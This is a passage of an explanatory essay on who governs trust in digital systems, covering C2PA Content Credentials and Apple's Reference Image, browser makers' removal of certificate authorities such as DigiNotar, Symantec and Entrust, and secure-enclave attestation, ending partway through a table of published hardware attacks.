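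To join, a maker signs the legal agreement and supplies evidence about its product. *How to Submit to the C2PA Conformance Program*, a guide from the certificate seller SSL.com, describes the main security document, in which the maker explains how the product creates its signing keys, where it stores them and how it prevents unauthorized use. Level 1 leaves the maker some freedom in how to do this, while Level 2 has stricter requirements, including hardware protection.

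A product's certificate includes its level, so verification tools can read the level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *C2PA conformance program* explains that a device may receive a lower level than its model's maximum. For example, a phone model might qualify for Level 2, but a phone of that model with outdated security software might get a Level 1 certificate.

Few readers will see the difference between certificate levels. In January 2026, Young and colleagues found that C2PA had not yet given platforms guidance on how the levels should affect what they display. One website might show the level, another might hide credentials with a low level, and a third might put the same badge on everything. Readers of the third couldn't tell a Level 2 certificate from a Level 1 certificate, despite the careful work behind Level 2.

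### What has gone wrong

The most common failure is losing the record of a picture's origin. Social media platforms strip it, and anyone can remove it by taking a screenshot, so a forger can hide the origin without breaking any cryptography.

False claims with valid signatures are rarer but more damaging, because verification then makes them look true. In the best-known case, Nikon released a software update in August 2025 that let its Z6III camera attach Content Credentials. Within weeks, photographer Adam Horshack showed that the camera could put a valid signature on a picture from another source. Nikon suspended the service in September and then revoked all the certificates it had issued.

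The signature scheme had worked correctly, and the fault was in the camera, but honest photographers who had signed pictures during those weeks lost their proof along with any forgers. Other makers' certificates stayed valid, so only Nikon's customers were affected. The public may not make that distinction, though, and one careless maker can harm the reputation of a label that hundreds of companies share.

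Nikon had a signing system fail under each arrangement, its own in 2011 and the shared standard in 2025. The open standard did not make Nikon's camera secure, but it came with a revocation procedure, and this time Nikon used it within weeks of the discovery. Two failures at one company are weak evidence, though, and Nikon may have learned to take such reports more seriously.

A truthful record can also cause trouble. In November 2026, MacTechNews' *Aufdringliche KI* reported that *The New York Times* had told freelance photographers not to use Photoshop 28 for its assignments. The newspaper's picture editors explained that the program uses generative AI in ways its users don't always notice, and that the metadata may then label the edits as AI-generated. According to Wikipedia's *Content Authenticity Initiative*, the newspaper founded that initiative in 2019 with Twitter and Photoshop's maker,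 Adobe, to promote records of this kind. Its decision is consistent with that aim, since the labels can reveal edits it does not want, but a photographer who only meant to remove a speck of dust could lose a sale.

Young and colleagues describe a deliberate version of this problem, which they call a reversal attack. Someone discredits a real photograph by using an AI tool to make a trivial change to it. The tool correctly records that it used AI, and a website reduces the record to a label that makes the whole picture look fake. The researchers propose showing readers which part of the picture changed, along with a thumbnail of the original. A detailed record therefore has an advantage over a simple "AI" badge, but only on websites that display the detail.

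### Signed records, watermarks and fingerprints together

Because people can easily strip a signed record, Young and colleagues examined whether watermarks and fingerprints could support it. A watermark can carry a number that leads to a copy of the manifest in a database. A fingerprint is a short code that software computes from a picture's general appearance. Unlike a SHA-256 hash, it stays the same or nearly the same after small changes to the picture, so a database search can find close copies.

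| Method | What it does well | Main weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Signed record | Proves an exact match with the signed file and gives a detailed history | Anyone can remove it, and the signer may have recorded something false |
| Watermark | Survives many edits and can lead back to a lost record | Detection can be wrong, and skilled attackers can remove or forge the mark |
| Fingerprint | Finds near-copies without changing the picture | Different pictures can match, so a person has to review the results, and the database is expensive |

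The team imagined a picture that an AI system generates and signs in a secure data centre, using all three methods. They listed 60 combinations of results that a checker might get after various attacks and errors, such as a missing manifest with a readable watermark and an ambiguous fingerprint. In 20 of the 60, the checker could be highly confident about the picture's origin. All 20 depended on an exact hash match, either because the file still contained a valid manifest that matched the picture or because the watermark led to a stored manifest that did.

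The researchers did not measure how often each combination occurs, so these figures don't mean that a third of pictures would pass. They expect most files to have no usable record until more companies adopt C2PA. If a social media platform strips the manifest but leaves the picture data alone, the watermark can fully restore the proof because the hash still matches exactly. If the platform also compresses the picture, which is common, the hash changes and confidence drops to low. The reader can still find the original record, but has to compare its thumbnail with the picture by eye.

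Fingerprints never produced high confidence without an exact match from one of the other routes. Young and colleagues recommend them for investigators, who can examine a possible match by hand, and suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results. This would prevent many false alarms, but the researchers acknowledge that it could also put a witness with an old phone at a disadvantage if people begin to distrust every picture without a credential.

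The study's most awkward finding for camera makers is that a conventional offline camera cannot give high-confidence results, because security depends on where the signing takes place. In a data centre, professional administrators protect the keys and the signing software. On an ordinary computer, the owner can alter or replace almost any program, including the one that writes the manifest. The hardware may stop a thief from copying the key, but it does much less to stop an altered program from using it. Phones are better protected because their operating systems shield apps from one another and from the phone's owner. Young and colleagues concluded that camera makers need to build secure enclaves into their devices. Researchers at a founding member of C2PA had thus made part of Apple's case eight months before Apple did.

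### Apple's two objections

In its paper on Reference Image, Apple objects that C2PA systems attach their record after capture and are vulnerable at every editing step, and that "a viewer has no way to detect such a failure." This is partly true. If someone alters the flood picture after the newspaper signs it, any verification tool will detect the change. But suppose malicious software on the photographer's computer makes the editing program add a body to the water and record only a crop. The program signs the result, the newspaper signs it again, and every check succeeds. The reader will find out only if somebody discovers the compromise and the certificate authority revokes the program's certificate, or if the original photograph turns up.

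Apple avoids this problem mainly by leaving editing out. Its reference image is an unedited picture that the photographer keeps beside the edited one. Someone with a C2PA camera can do much the same by saving the original file with its first manifest, and a newspaper can ask for that file before publishing. An iPhone gives no better protection to the edited version that most readers see, although they can compare it with the reference image if the photographer shares both.

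Apple has the stronger argument about signing inside the camera. Its sensor signs the raw data before other software can alter it, while makers of C2PA cameras have usually signed after processing. C2PA does not require them to wait. Its security requirements describe what a product must protect and leave the method to the maker, so a company could sign at the sensor and put the result in a standard manifest. Apple's criticism therefore applies more to the products on sale than to the format. But a coalition that admits many products has to accept some weaker ones, and a newspaper that receives a credential needs to know whether it came from a stronger or weaker product.

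Apple's other objection is about privacy. In a passage that Schneier quotes, the company writes that other systems "require a photographer or institution to vouch for an image using their own credentials," which could endanger people in conflict zones. This overstates what C2PA requires. An older C2PA specification explicitly allowed signers to be anonymous or use a pseudonym. Version 2.3, from December 2025, omits that sentence from the same passage, but its trust list covers certificates for hardware and software, so a photographer does not need one in their own name.

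A certificate can help reveal who took a picture even if it names no one. If a camera signs every picture with the same certificate, anyone can see that an anonymous photograph from a protest and a signed holiday picture came from the same device. Google designed its Pixel 10 phone to use a new key and certificate for each photograph, so that outsiders cannot link them that way. C2PA lets each maker decide whether to do this, so photographers have to find out how their own camera behaves. Apple gives everyone who takes a reference image the same protection from outsiders.

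The rest of the manifest may reveal more than the signature does, because it can include a location, the creator's name and a list of edits. *Privacy Identity and Trust in C2PA*, a technical review by the research group World Privacy Forum, examines these risks to privacy and identity, along with forgery and the loss of metadata. It describes C2PA as a framework for sharing detailed, automated data about creators as well as their media. Every company that handles a file can collect the data that travel with it. C2PA "strongly encouraged" makers to let people control what goes into the record but did not require it.

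Durable Content Credentials, which use a watermark or fingerprint to find a manifest stored in a database, make this concern more serious. Deleting the manifest from a file doesn't delete the copy in the database, and C2PA lets database operators set their own privacy policies. The feature that restores a newspaper's credit line could therefore also restore a location that someone had tried to remove. It matters a great deal whether that person knew about the stored copy and agreed to it.

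C2PA does not seem to have replied to Apple publicly. Its fullest defence is a September 2025 paper, which responds to earlier critics and came out a year before Apple's system. The coalition argues there that the specification is separate from the products that implement it, and that the conformance programme is the way to keep bad products out. This only partly answers the privacy objection, because a camera can conform and still make its pictures easy to link. How well it answers the security objection depends on how thoroughly the programme examines products, and in the first phase makers assessed their own.

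### How open is the coalition?

Adobe, Arm, the BBC, Intel, Microsoft and the photo-verification company Truepic founded C2PA in February 2021. It operates within the Linux Foundation, a non-profit that hosts shared technology projects. 9to5Mac reported in August 2026 that more than 500 companies had joined. Any member can take part in the technical working group, which writes the specification and makes decisions by consensus. Smaller groups work on subjects such as threats and harms, live video and AI.

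A steering committee with 11 members sits above them. Andrew Jenks, who chaired the coalition when Google joined the committee in 2024, works for Microsoft and co-wrote its media integrity study. C2PA's account of its organisation does not give its budget or membership fees. The technical working group is also responsible for the conformance programme, so C2PA writes the rules, decides who has followed them and keeps the list of those who pass. Independent businesses issue the certificates, but only to products that C2PA has approved.

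This favours large companies, which can afford to send engineers to the meetings and are likely to have their products on the list early. A small camera maker may struggle to pay for a certificate and for preparing the security evidence. An excluded company would first have to appeal to an organisation in which its rivals have strong influence, although none of this shows that C2PA has treated a competitor unfairly.

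Outside scrutiny has also been limited. In September 2025, C2PA wrote that it had not requested any independent reviews of its specifications, though outsiders had produced some. It named two public reviews, one by the US standards agency NIST and one by the National Security Agency and its foreign partners. The second, the US Department of Defense's *Content Credentials*, encourages organisations to start preparing for the technology, so it is closer to official advice than to a security audit. Young and colleagues want C2PA to arrange ongoing attempts to break both its specifications and the products that use them.

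Outsiders have a remedy with C2PA that they lack with Apple. Because the format is public, another organisation can publish its own trust list, as IPTC has for news publishers. If C2PA became too lax or too restrictive, newspapers could agree on different trust anchors without changing any cameras. But a conforming verification tool has to consult C2PA's list, and most people will use whatever list comes with their browser or phone. A rival list would have little effect until browser and phone makers chose to load it.

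## The case for open protocols enforced by a few companies

Since the 1990s, browser makers have decided which certificate authorities' signatures to accept for websites. Anyone may use the public specifications to write a browser, run a secure website or set up a certificate authority, and hundreds of organisations issue certificates. But an authority can sell very few certificates unless Google, Apple, Microsoft and Mozilla put its key on their trust lists.

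Supporters of this mixed arrangement argue that it keeps the benefits of competition without asking competitors to police each other. A browser maker can decide on its own to stop accepting certificates from a careless seller, whereas a coalition of certificate sellers would need votes to expel it from companies that might be expelled next.

### From Netscape's protocol to a public standard

Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind secure websites, began as Netscape's proprietary Secure Sockets Layer (SSL). Netscape, which made the most popular browser at the time, released SSL in 1995 so that people could safely send credit card numbers to online shops. Outside researchers found serious flaws in it, and Netscape published a redesigned version the following year. By then Microsoft had introduced a competing protocol, and it looked as though website owners might have to support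 both.

The two companies agreed to hand the work to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), a standards body whose working groups anyone can join. In January 1999 the IETF published TLS 1.0, which differed only slightly from Netscape's last version. Tim Dierks, who edited the standard, later recalled that the group chose a new name partly to avoid seeming to rubber-stamp Netscape's design.

Supporters of vertical integration and of open standards can both draw on this history. Netscape got a working protocol to the public without waiting for a committee. The standard outlived the company, whose browser AOL abandoned in 2008. The IETF published a much stronger version, TLS 1.3, in 2018. A split with Microsoft would have held back online shopping for both companies, so Netscape had a commercial reason to give up control. A company without a strong rival might have kept the protocol to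 itself.

### How a browser checks a website

When a customer opens her bank's website, her browser does roughly the following:

1. It receives the bank's certificate, along with the certificate of the authority that signed it.
2. It checks that the address is the one she asked for and that the certificate has not expired.
3. It follows the signatures up to an anchor on its trust list.
4. It consults its records of revoked certificates and looks for proof that the certificate is in public logs.
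5. It has the server sign part of the exchange, which shows that the server holds the private key and is not just presenting a copy of somebody else's certificate.

If no anchor on the list supports the certificate, the customer may see a warning or an error page instead of her bank's website. Chromium's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025), from the open-source project behind Chrome, calls the list a root store. Chrome uses its own root store on most systems but not on iPhones, because Apple's policies don't allow it, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024).

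The check confirms only that the server has a valid certificate for that address. A scammer who registers a misspelling of the bank's address can get a valid certificate for it.

### One weak authority among hundreds

Any authority on the list can normally sign a certificate for any website. The bank may choose its own authority with great care, but browsers will also accept a certificate in the bank's name from a careless one on the other side of the world. The figures here are illustrative, but they show how the risk adds up. If a browser trusts 100 authorities, and each independently has a 1% chance of failing in a year, the chance that at least one fails is

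1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%

Now suppose the bank could name two independent authorities in advance, and browsers insisted on signatures from both. A forger would need both to fail in the same year:

0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, or 0.01%

Naming the signers in advance matters a great deal, because if signatures from any two of the 100 were enough, the chance that at least two fail would be about 26%.

Real failures are not fully independent either. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) describes a break-in at the Dutch authority DigiNotar, where the intruder left a signature on a server. Investigators had seen the same signature a few months earlier, after a breach at Comodo, a much larger authority. One capable attacker can threaten several authorities, so a second signature would help less than the 0.01% suggests. There were also far more than 100 possible points of failure.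 In 2014, between 250 and 700 organisations in 57 countries could issue certificates that browsers accepted.

Dutch researchers who examined the certificate market that year explained why buyers had little reason to leave a careless authority, as customers in most markets would. A careful authority could not protect its customers from a forger who used a careless one, and buyers could not see how well any authority guarded its keys. Audits did not help much, since DigiNotar had passed them.

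Buyers could therefore learn almost nothing about safety from prices. One of Symantec's brands sold a basic certificate for $149 and had a much larger market share than a company selling an equivalent one for $16. For certificates requiring more checks on the owner, the market leader charged about $1,000 and held 63% of the market, while GoDaddy charged $100 and held 5%. Buyers were paying partly for extra services and partly for a brand they could defend to shareholders and regulators if something went wrong.

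They were also paying to reduce the risk that browsers would stop accepting their certificates. Three companies had issued about 75% of the certificates on the public web, and a single GoDaddy authority had signed 26% of the valid ones, so removing it would have set off warnings on a quarter of secure websites. A buyer who wanted uninterrupted service could sensibly choose a large authority even after attackers had broken into it, because browser makers would hesitate to remove it. The researchers compared such authorities to banks that are too big to fail.

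### DigiNotar's removal

DigiNotar was a certificate authority small enough to be allowed to fail. On 19 July 2011, its staff found during a routine check that someone had been issuing certificates in other organisations' names. They revoked the ones they found and hired a security firm, and by the end of the month they believed they had contained the problem. They did not notify Mozilla, although some of the certificates were for one of its websites.

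On 28 August a Gmail user in Iran posted on a Google support forum that Chrome had shown him a warning. DigiNotar's systems had issued a certificate for Google's websites, and an attacker had been using it for weeks to intercept people's connections. Hoogstraaten and colleagues counted 298,140 affected internet addresses, 95% of them in Iran. This only roughly indicates how many people were affected, since several can share an address and one person can use several. The investigators identified 531 rogue certificates but could not rule out others, because the intruder had tampered with the records.

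Mozilla removed DigiNotar within days, and its *DigiNotar Removal Follow Up* (2011) gave three reasons: the company had not disclosed the breach, nobody knew how many false certificates existed, and attackers were already using them. Mozilla had kept Comodo after an earlier breach because Comodo had detected the false certificates, contained the damage and reported it immediately. Mozilla was punishing concealment more than the break-in, which gave other certificate authorities a reason to report their own breaches.

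At first, Mozilla exempted the certificates that DigiNotar issued for the Dutch government, because the government's computer security team thought the intruder had not reached them. The government withdrew that assurance after an audit and publicly renounced DigiNotar on 3 September. Most browser makers that had not yet removed the company then did. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September, 23 days after the forum post.

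Vertical integration contributed a good deal to the discovery. Chrome rejected the certificate because Google had built an extra check for its own websites into its own browser. Most other website owners could not do that, and an Iranian visiting one of their sites would probably have seen nothing wrong.

### Certificate Transparency

Google engineers developed Certificate Transparency to help website owners spot forged certificates. Before issuing a certificate, a certificate authority submits it to public transparency logs. Each log returns a signed time-stamp, which is a promise to publish the entry, normally within 24 hours. The authority attaches the time-stamps to the certificate, and a browser that enforces the system rejects certificates without enough of them. Website owners can then search the logs for certificates in their name or pay a company to watch for them. DigiNotar's false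 Google certificate went publicly undetected for seven weeks, but with working logs, Google could have found it in about a day.

A forger who has broken into a certificate authority now also has to get time-stamps from independent log operators, and honest operators will publish the forged certificate. This safeguard is weaker than requiring two authorities to vouch for a website, because log operators record certificates without judging whether they are genuine. A forged certificate can still work until someone notices it and gets it blocked.

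Certificate authorities had little reason to volunteer for a system that exposes their mistakes, so browser makers made it compulsory. Chrome first required logging in 2015, for the certificates that involve the most checks on their owners, and extended the requirement to all certificates issued after April 2018. Apple followed that October. Firefox did not enforce it until February 2025. The Dutch researchers were right in 2014 when they wrote that no technical remedy of this kind was close to wide adoption. That changed because Google and Apple could refuse certificates that were not in the logs.

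### Removing Symantec

In January 2015, Symantec's certificates accounted for more than 30% of all valid certificates. Later that year, Google discovered that Symantec had issued certificates for Google's own domains without permission, and it required Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016. On 19 January 2017, Andrew Ayer, the founder of the certificate company SSLMate, publicly reported suspicious Symantec certificates he had found in the logs.

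In *Final Decision by Google on Symantec*, Markham (2017) sent Mozilla's community correspondence showing how the case grew. Symantec first reported 127 affected certificates. By March, Google had counted at least 30,000, issued over several years, and had concluded that Symantec had let at least four other organisations issue certificates without proper supervision. Redmond Magazine (2017) reported that Symantec disputed the charge. Symantec had not properly validated the 30,000 certificates, but this does not mean that they were forged or used in an attack.

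Google could not suddenly stop trusting Symantec's certificates, as Mozilla had done with DigiNotar's. Firefox data showed that Symantec's certificates accounted for 42% of the browser's certificate checks, so sudden removal would have caused warnings across the web and taught people to ignore them. Google instead proposed a gradual withdrawal, discussed it in public for four months, and settled on a timetable that Chromium's *Symantec Legacy PKI* sets out in three steps. Chrome 65 rejected certificates that the old Symantec system issued after 1 December 2017. Chrome 66 rejected those issued before June 2016, when compulsory logging began. Chrome 70, released in October 2018, rejected the rest over several weeks.

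Symantec decided to sell its certificate business to its competitor DigiCert rather than build a new system, as Google reported in *Chrome’s Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates* (2017). Many website owners didn't replace their Symantec certificates, despite the long notice and DigiCert's free replacements. Mozilla postponed the final step in Firefox's distrust of these certificates because well over 1% of the million most popular websites still used them, as it explained in *Delaying Further Symantec TLS Certificate Distrust*.

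Chrome 70 came twenty-one months after Ayer's post. The Dutch researchers were therefore right that size protects an authority, but Symantec's size protected it only temporarily, giving it time and a buyer.

### Entrust and eMudhra

Entrust lost its place in 2024 without any comparable attack. Google complained of six years of broken rules and unmet promises, and argued that an authority's benefits to Chrome's users must exceed the risk of trusting it. Replying for Entrust in *Thoughts on the Google Chrome Announcement*, Wilkinson (2024) said the company had misread the industry's rules and, while correcting that, made further errors that did not affect security. He also admitted that, to give customers more flexibility, Entrust had let them keep faulty certificates past the five-day deadline for revocation.

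That flexibility did much to damage trust in Entrust. The company had promised in 2020 to act faster, and Mozilla asked it for measurable targets and a timetable before deciding its case. Wilson (2024), in *Mozilla's Decision on Entrust's Root CA Certificates used for TLS*, concluded that the new promises were not meaningfully different from those Entrust had already broken. An authority that puts its customers' convenience ahead of revocation may well do the same when a certificate is dangerous, so the browser makers had a reasonable case even though they could not identify anyone who had been harmed.

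By then, browsers could also drop an authority more gently, by refusing only its new certificates. Chrome refused Entrust certificates issued after 11 November 2024, and Firefox refused those issued after 30 November, while older ones could keep working until they expired. To tell when a certificate was issued, Chrome used time-stamps from public logs, which an authority cannot easily backdate, while Firefox used the date in the certificate, which the authority writes itself. Entrust arranged for another authority, SSL.com, to issue certificates for its customers, and in January 2025 it announced the sale of its public certificate business to Sectigo (Entrust, 2025).

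The method worked less well outside the browsers. Much other software, especially on Linux, copies Mozilla's trust list. Ayer surveyed these programs in *The Entrust Distrust Will Be More Disruptive Than Intended* and found that the vast majority could not apply the cut-off date correctly. Most would keep accepting new Entrust certificates, and some would reject even the old ones. Mozilla's decision affected mail servers and other systems unrelated to Firefox in ways Mozilla had not intended.

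The threat of removal has not made every authority careful. On 30 May 2025, Google announced in another notice titled *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* that Chrome would stop trusting Chunghwa Telecom and Netlock by default. On 17 October 2026, a researcher reported that eight signing keys belonging to eMudhra, an Indian authority, were so poorly made that outsiders could work out their private halves. Google blocked the keys without users having to update or restart their browsers (*Protecting Chrome and Android Users from Compromised eMudhra Intermediate CA Certificates*, 2026).

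Chrome then removed one of eMudhra's two trust anchors. eMudhra announced that it would leave the business but did not convince Google that its other keys were sound, and the Chrome Root Program's *Upcoming change for eMudhra CA certificates included in the Chrome Root Store* also set a cut-off for new certificates under the remaining anchor. eMudhra first estimated that its customers had about 30,000 certificates to replace, according to EconoTimes' *Google to Remove emSign ECC Root CA* (2026).

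| Authority | What went wrong | What happened to the company | How long removal took |
|---|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | An intruder issued at least 531 certificates, and the company did not tell browser makers | Bankruptcy | About a week from the first public warning |
| Symantec | It failed to validate certificates and to supervise partners | Sold the business to DigiCert | 21 months from the public report to Chrome 70 |
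| Entrust | It broke industry rules and its own promises for years | Sold the business to Sectigo | Four and a half months from Google's announcement to Chrome's cut-off |
| eMudhra | Outsiders could work out eight of its private keys | Left the market | Days to block the keys, longer for the remaining anchor |

### Why the threat works for websites

A warning page drives away a website's visitors, so its owner cannot ignore a browser maker's decision. The owner can comply quite easily by buying a certificate from another authority or getting a free one from the non-profit Let's Encrypt. Browser makers can be strict with certificate authorities because website owners can switch to another one.

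Content Credentials meet neither condition. Phones and social media platforms display pictures without credentials, so a camera is still usable if its maker loses its place on C2PA's trust list. When Nikon revoked its certificates, its photographers could not have another company sign the pictures they had already taken. Large platforms would have to treat unsigned pictures less favourably to give a trust list for media the same force.

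### Power without a public mandate

People have complained that browser makers have no right to this power since at least the DigiNotar case. A reader, Ken Dawber, commented under Mozilla's announcement, calling Mozilla "Judge, Jury and Executioner" and objecting that innocent customers were suffering without due process. Daniel Veditz, a Mozilla developer, replied that DigiNotar had no right to a place in Mozilla's products and that people who disagreed could use another browser.

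His answer works better for users than for website owners, who cannot choose their visitors' browsers and have to satisfy all the main ones. A company can override Chrome's decision on its own computers by installing the rejected authority's key, but it cannot do that on the public's computers. The enforcers also have their own interests. Google runs a certificate authority that competes with those it judges, and most of Mozilla's income comes from a search agreement with Google.

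In the Symantec case, Google invited public comment and changed its dates considerably, but it made the final choice as a decision about its own product. Markham told Mozilla's community that unless it decided otherwise within days, Mozilla would accept Google's dates. This process was still more open than Microsoft's or Apple's. Google noted during the discussion that neither company publicly announced changes to its trust list before making them.

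The European Union tried to take part of the decision away from these companies. Its 2014 eIDAS regulation, on electronic identification and trust services, created "qualified" website certificates, which also state who runs the site. Only authorities approved by an EU country can issue them. Browser makers gave this status little weight, and in 2021 the European Commission proposed a new Article 45 that would oblige browsers to recognise the certificates and display the owner's identity. Its supporters wanted people to see which company ran a website. They also objected to a few American organisations deciding whether an authority that met European law could do business in Europe.

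Hundreds of security researchers signed an open letter against the draft in November 2023, and Mozilla campaigned against it. They feared that browser makers would no longer be able to set stricter security requirements or promptly remove a government-approved authority, and that any of the 27 member states might then use such an authority to intercept people's traffic across the Union. DigiNotar was a good example, because it had been an approved authority in the Netherlands and the government's assurance about it had lasted only days.

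Lawmakers kept the obligation but added safeguards. Under the version that took effect in May 2024, a browser maker with substantiated concerns about a security breach may take precautionary measures against particular certificates. It must notify the Commission and the national supervisor. The supervisor then investigates and can ask the browser maker to lift the measures if the certificates keep their approved status. The law also affirms browser makers' freedom to secure web traffic as they see fit.

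That seems a fair compromise for a case like DigiNotar's, because the browser maker can act first and justify itself to a public body afterwards. A case like Entrust's would be harder, because years of broken promises may not amount to a substantiated concern about a breach, even though they are a good reason to stop trusting an authority.

### The vote for 47-day certificates

Certificate authorities and browser makers agree common rules in the CA/Browser Forum, where a proposal needs two thirds of the authorities' votes and a majority of the browser makers'. In September 2019 the Forum voted on reducing the maximum lifetime of a certificate from 825 days to 398. The proposal failed because about two thirds of the authorities opposed it, although every browser maker that voted supported it. Five months later, Apple announced that its devices would reject longer-lived certificates issued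 from September 2020, and Google and Mozilla adopted the same limit. The authorities had to accept the shorter lifetime despite winning the vote, because nobody would buy a certificate that iPhones rejected.

In April 2025 the Forum approved Apple's proposal to shorten certificate lifetimes further. The limit fell to 200 days in March 2026 and will fall to 100 days in March 2027 and 47 days in March 2029. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla all supported the proposal, as did 25 authorities. Five authorities abstained and none voted against it. After 2019, the authorities had reason to think Apple might impose a shorter limit however they voted, and those that sell certificate-management software may have expected to profit.

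Much of the work falls on website owners, who have no vote. An organisation with 500 certificates that replaces each one just before it expires would go from about 460 replacements a year under the 398-day limit to about 3,900 under the 47-day limit. Software can replace certificates automatically on an ordinary web server, but older equipment may need a person to install each one.

The browser makers reply that a certificate only records what was true when the authority issued it. Websites change hands, keys leak, and browsers do not always learn of a revocation, so a certificate that expires soon limits the damage. Short lifetimes also make large authorities easier to remove. Google had already argued in the Symantec case that if no certificate lasted more than nine months, everyone could move to a new authority within that time. With a 47-day limit, a browser maker could refuse new certificates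 from a large, failing authority and the old ones would all expire in under seven weeks, provided the authority's customers could switch that quickly. The security argument is strong, but short lifetimes also make the browser makers' threats more effective.

The companies that enforce open protocols still set some rules without a vote. On 3 December 2026, Google announced in *Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome* (2026) that Chrome intends to stop trusting certificate authorities' keys of a common type, ECDSA P-256, on 15 March 2027. The change is part of a faster move towards cryptography that can withstand quantum computers. Website owners whose certificates depend on such a key have 102 days to replace them before Chrome's users see a full-page warning. Owners who want more time can complain to Google, but the only independent bodies they can appeal to are courts and competition regulators.

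## Which arrangement is more secure: the record of secure enclaves

Browser makers can drop a failing certificate authority because website owners have others to choose from. A customer who rents a secure enclave from a cloud company has much less choice. Intel, AMD and NVIDIA make most of the chips involved, and each company vouches only for its own. If one lost control of its keys, no competitor could vouch for the servers already running on its chips.

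Each of these companies is vertically integrated at the level of the chip: it designs the chip, writes its security firmware and issues the certificates for its keys. Other companies build the server, own the building that houses it and run the software. Published attacks on enclaves can therefore show how many faults arise within one company's work and how many arise where one company's work meets another's, which is where supporters of integration expect to find them.

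### Who has to trust whom

A secure enclave divides control of a rented server among three parties. As *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier on Security, 2025) describes, a cloud operator such as Microsoft runs the chip, a chip maker such as Intel secures it, and the customer controls the data.

The main secure enclave products protect different things. Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX), introduced in 2015, protects part of a program. Intel's newer Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's SEV-SNP protect a whole virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares a physical server with others. NVIDIA's confidential computing extends the protection to the graphics processors that run large AI models. According to *πCreds* (2026), many companies now run language models in enclaves, and many of those workloads slow down very little. *New physical attacks are quickly diluting secure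 enclave defenses* (Goodin, 2025) also reports that enclaves are used in blockchains, finance, defence work and virtually every cloud service.

According to *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026), the customer of an AMD enclave has to trust AMD to have built the chip without a backdoor, to guard its root keys and to write firmware without exploitable flaws. The customer also has to trust whoever houses the server not to tamper with the hardware while it is running, but does not have to trust the hypervisor, which is the cloud operator's software for running virtual machines, or the administrators who control it. The same company usually houses the server and runs the hypervisor, so the customer has to trust the technicians who handle the hardware while assuming that the company's administrators may be hostile.

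Enclaves also can't stop the operator from switching the machine off. Asad and colleagues, who work for a company that makes attestation tools, acknowledge that the customer has exchanged trust in many parties for trust in one.

### From the chip's key to the verifier

Suppose a hospital wants to run an AI model on patients' records in a rented virtual machine. It keeps the records encrypted and releases the key only after checking the machine's attestation.

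On an AMD server, a small security processor on the main chip measures the virtual machine as it loads. It takes each page of memory in turn and combines its hash with the result so far:

dᵢ = H(dᵢ₋₁, H(pageᵢ), addressᵢ, typeᵢ, permissionsᵢ)

The last value is the measurement. Because each step includes the one before it, even loading the same pages in a different order changes the measurement. The virtual machine then requests a signed report and can add 64 bytes of its own. It might use them for a hash of its public key and a random number the hospital has just sent, which shows the report is new and belongs to this connection.

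The hospital's software now does the following:

1. It gets AMD's certificate for this particular chip and follows the signatures up to AMD's root key, of which it already holds a copy.
2. It checks that AMD has not revoked the certificate and that the signature on the report is valid.
3. It compares the measurement with one that the hospital calculated from its own copy of the software.
4. It checks the 64 bytes, the firmware version and settings such as whether debugging is off.

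The firmware version needs special protection, because a dishonest operator could install old firmware with a known flaw and claim that it was new. AMD's solution is to give each version a different signing key. The factory fuses a secret, the root seed r, into every chip, and the chip hashes it repeatedly. In simplified form:

s₂₅₅ = r and sᵢ₋₁ = H(sᵢ)

Firmware with security version v receives only the seed sᵥ. It can hash that seed again to get the seeds for older versions, but it cannot reverse the hash to get the seed for a newer one. Anyone who learns r, however, can calculate the key for every version.

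Intel's chain has an extra link. *Proof of Cloud* (Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues, 2025) explains that on a TDX server, one enclave written by Intel creates the attestation key, and another certifies it with a key specific to that processor. Intel certifies the processor's key. NVIDIA's graphics processors produce their own attestations, so a customer who uses both kinds of chip has to check both attestations and confirm that they came from the same computer.

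### Who may verify, and who may vouch

Intel originally controlled launch and verification as well. Developers releasing an SGX enclave needed Intel to approve the key that signed it. Anyone checking an attestation had to send it to Intel's online service and accept the answer. Intel could therefore block a product, see how often people checked each service that used SGX, and stop all verification by shutting down its own online service.

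From 2018, Intel let the owners of newer servers decide which enclaves could start. It also released software that lets cloud operators and customers verify attestations on their own machines, using certificates downloaded from Intel. It closed its original online attestation service in April 2025. Operators and customers can now run the verification themselves, but they must still trust Intel because every valid certificate chain ends at Intel's root key.

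In January 2023, the IETF, which also maintains TLS, published RFC 9334, a vendor-neutral description of the process called the Remote ATtestation procedureS (RATS) architecture. In its terms, the hospital's virtual machine is the attester and supplies evidence. A verifier checks the evidence against reference values (measurements of acceptable software) and endorsements (statements in which someone vouches for the hardware). The verifier's result goes to the relying party, which decides whether to release the data.

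One organisation can fill several roles. The hospital in the example is both verifier and relying party, but it could pay another company to be the verifier. The attester can also get a result from a verifier and show it to many relying parties, as a traveller shows a passport.

RATS makes it easier to write one verifier for several makes of chip, but as an architecture it does not require chip makers to use the same file format. A companion standard from 2025 defines a common format for claims, yet Intel and AMD servers still produce their own kinds of report. RATS also lets the maker decide what the chip measures, how it protects its keys and who endorses them. *TEE Anchor* (Sakurai, 2026) notes that the maker endorses them itself, through certificates under its own root.

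An open verifier therefore cannot detect a dishonest manufacturer. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that the protocol would not stop a chip maker and a spy agency from jointly producing a valid attestation for a fake enclave. This would not let them read an enclave that was already running, but they could add the fake one to a network, where its signature would pass every check.

### Five published attacks

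Academic researchers have repeatedly broken these products with very little money. The table covers five attacks from December 2024 to May 2026.

| Attack | Target | Access needed | Cost | What it broke | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadRAM, December 2024 | AMD SEV-SNP | A memory module, in some cases through software | About $10 | Protection against tampering with memory | AMD added a check at start-up |
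| Battering RAM, September 2025 | Intel SGX and AMD SEV-SNP | Brief physical access | Under €50 | Secrecy of protected memory | Out of scope |
| WireTap, October 2025 | Intel SGX on older servers | Physical access | Under $1,000 | An attestation key | Out of scope |
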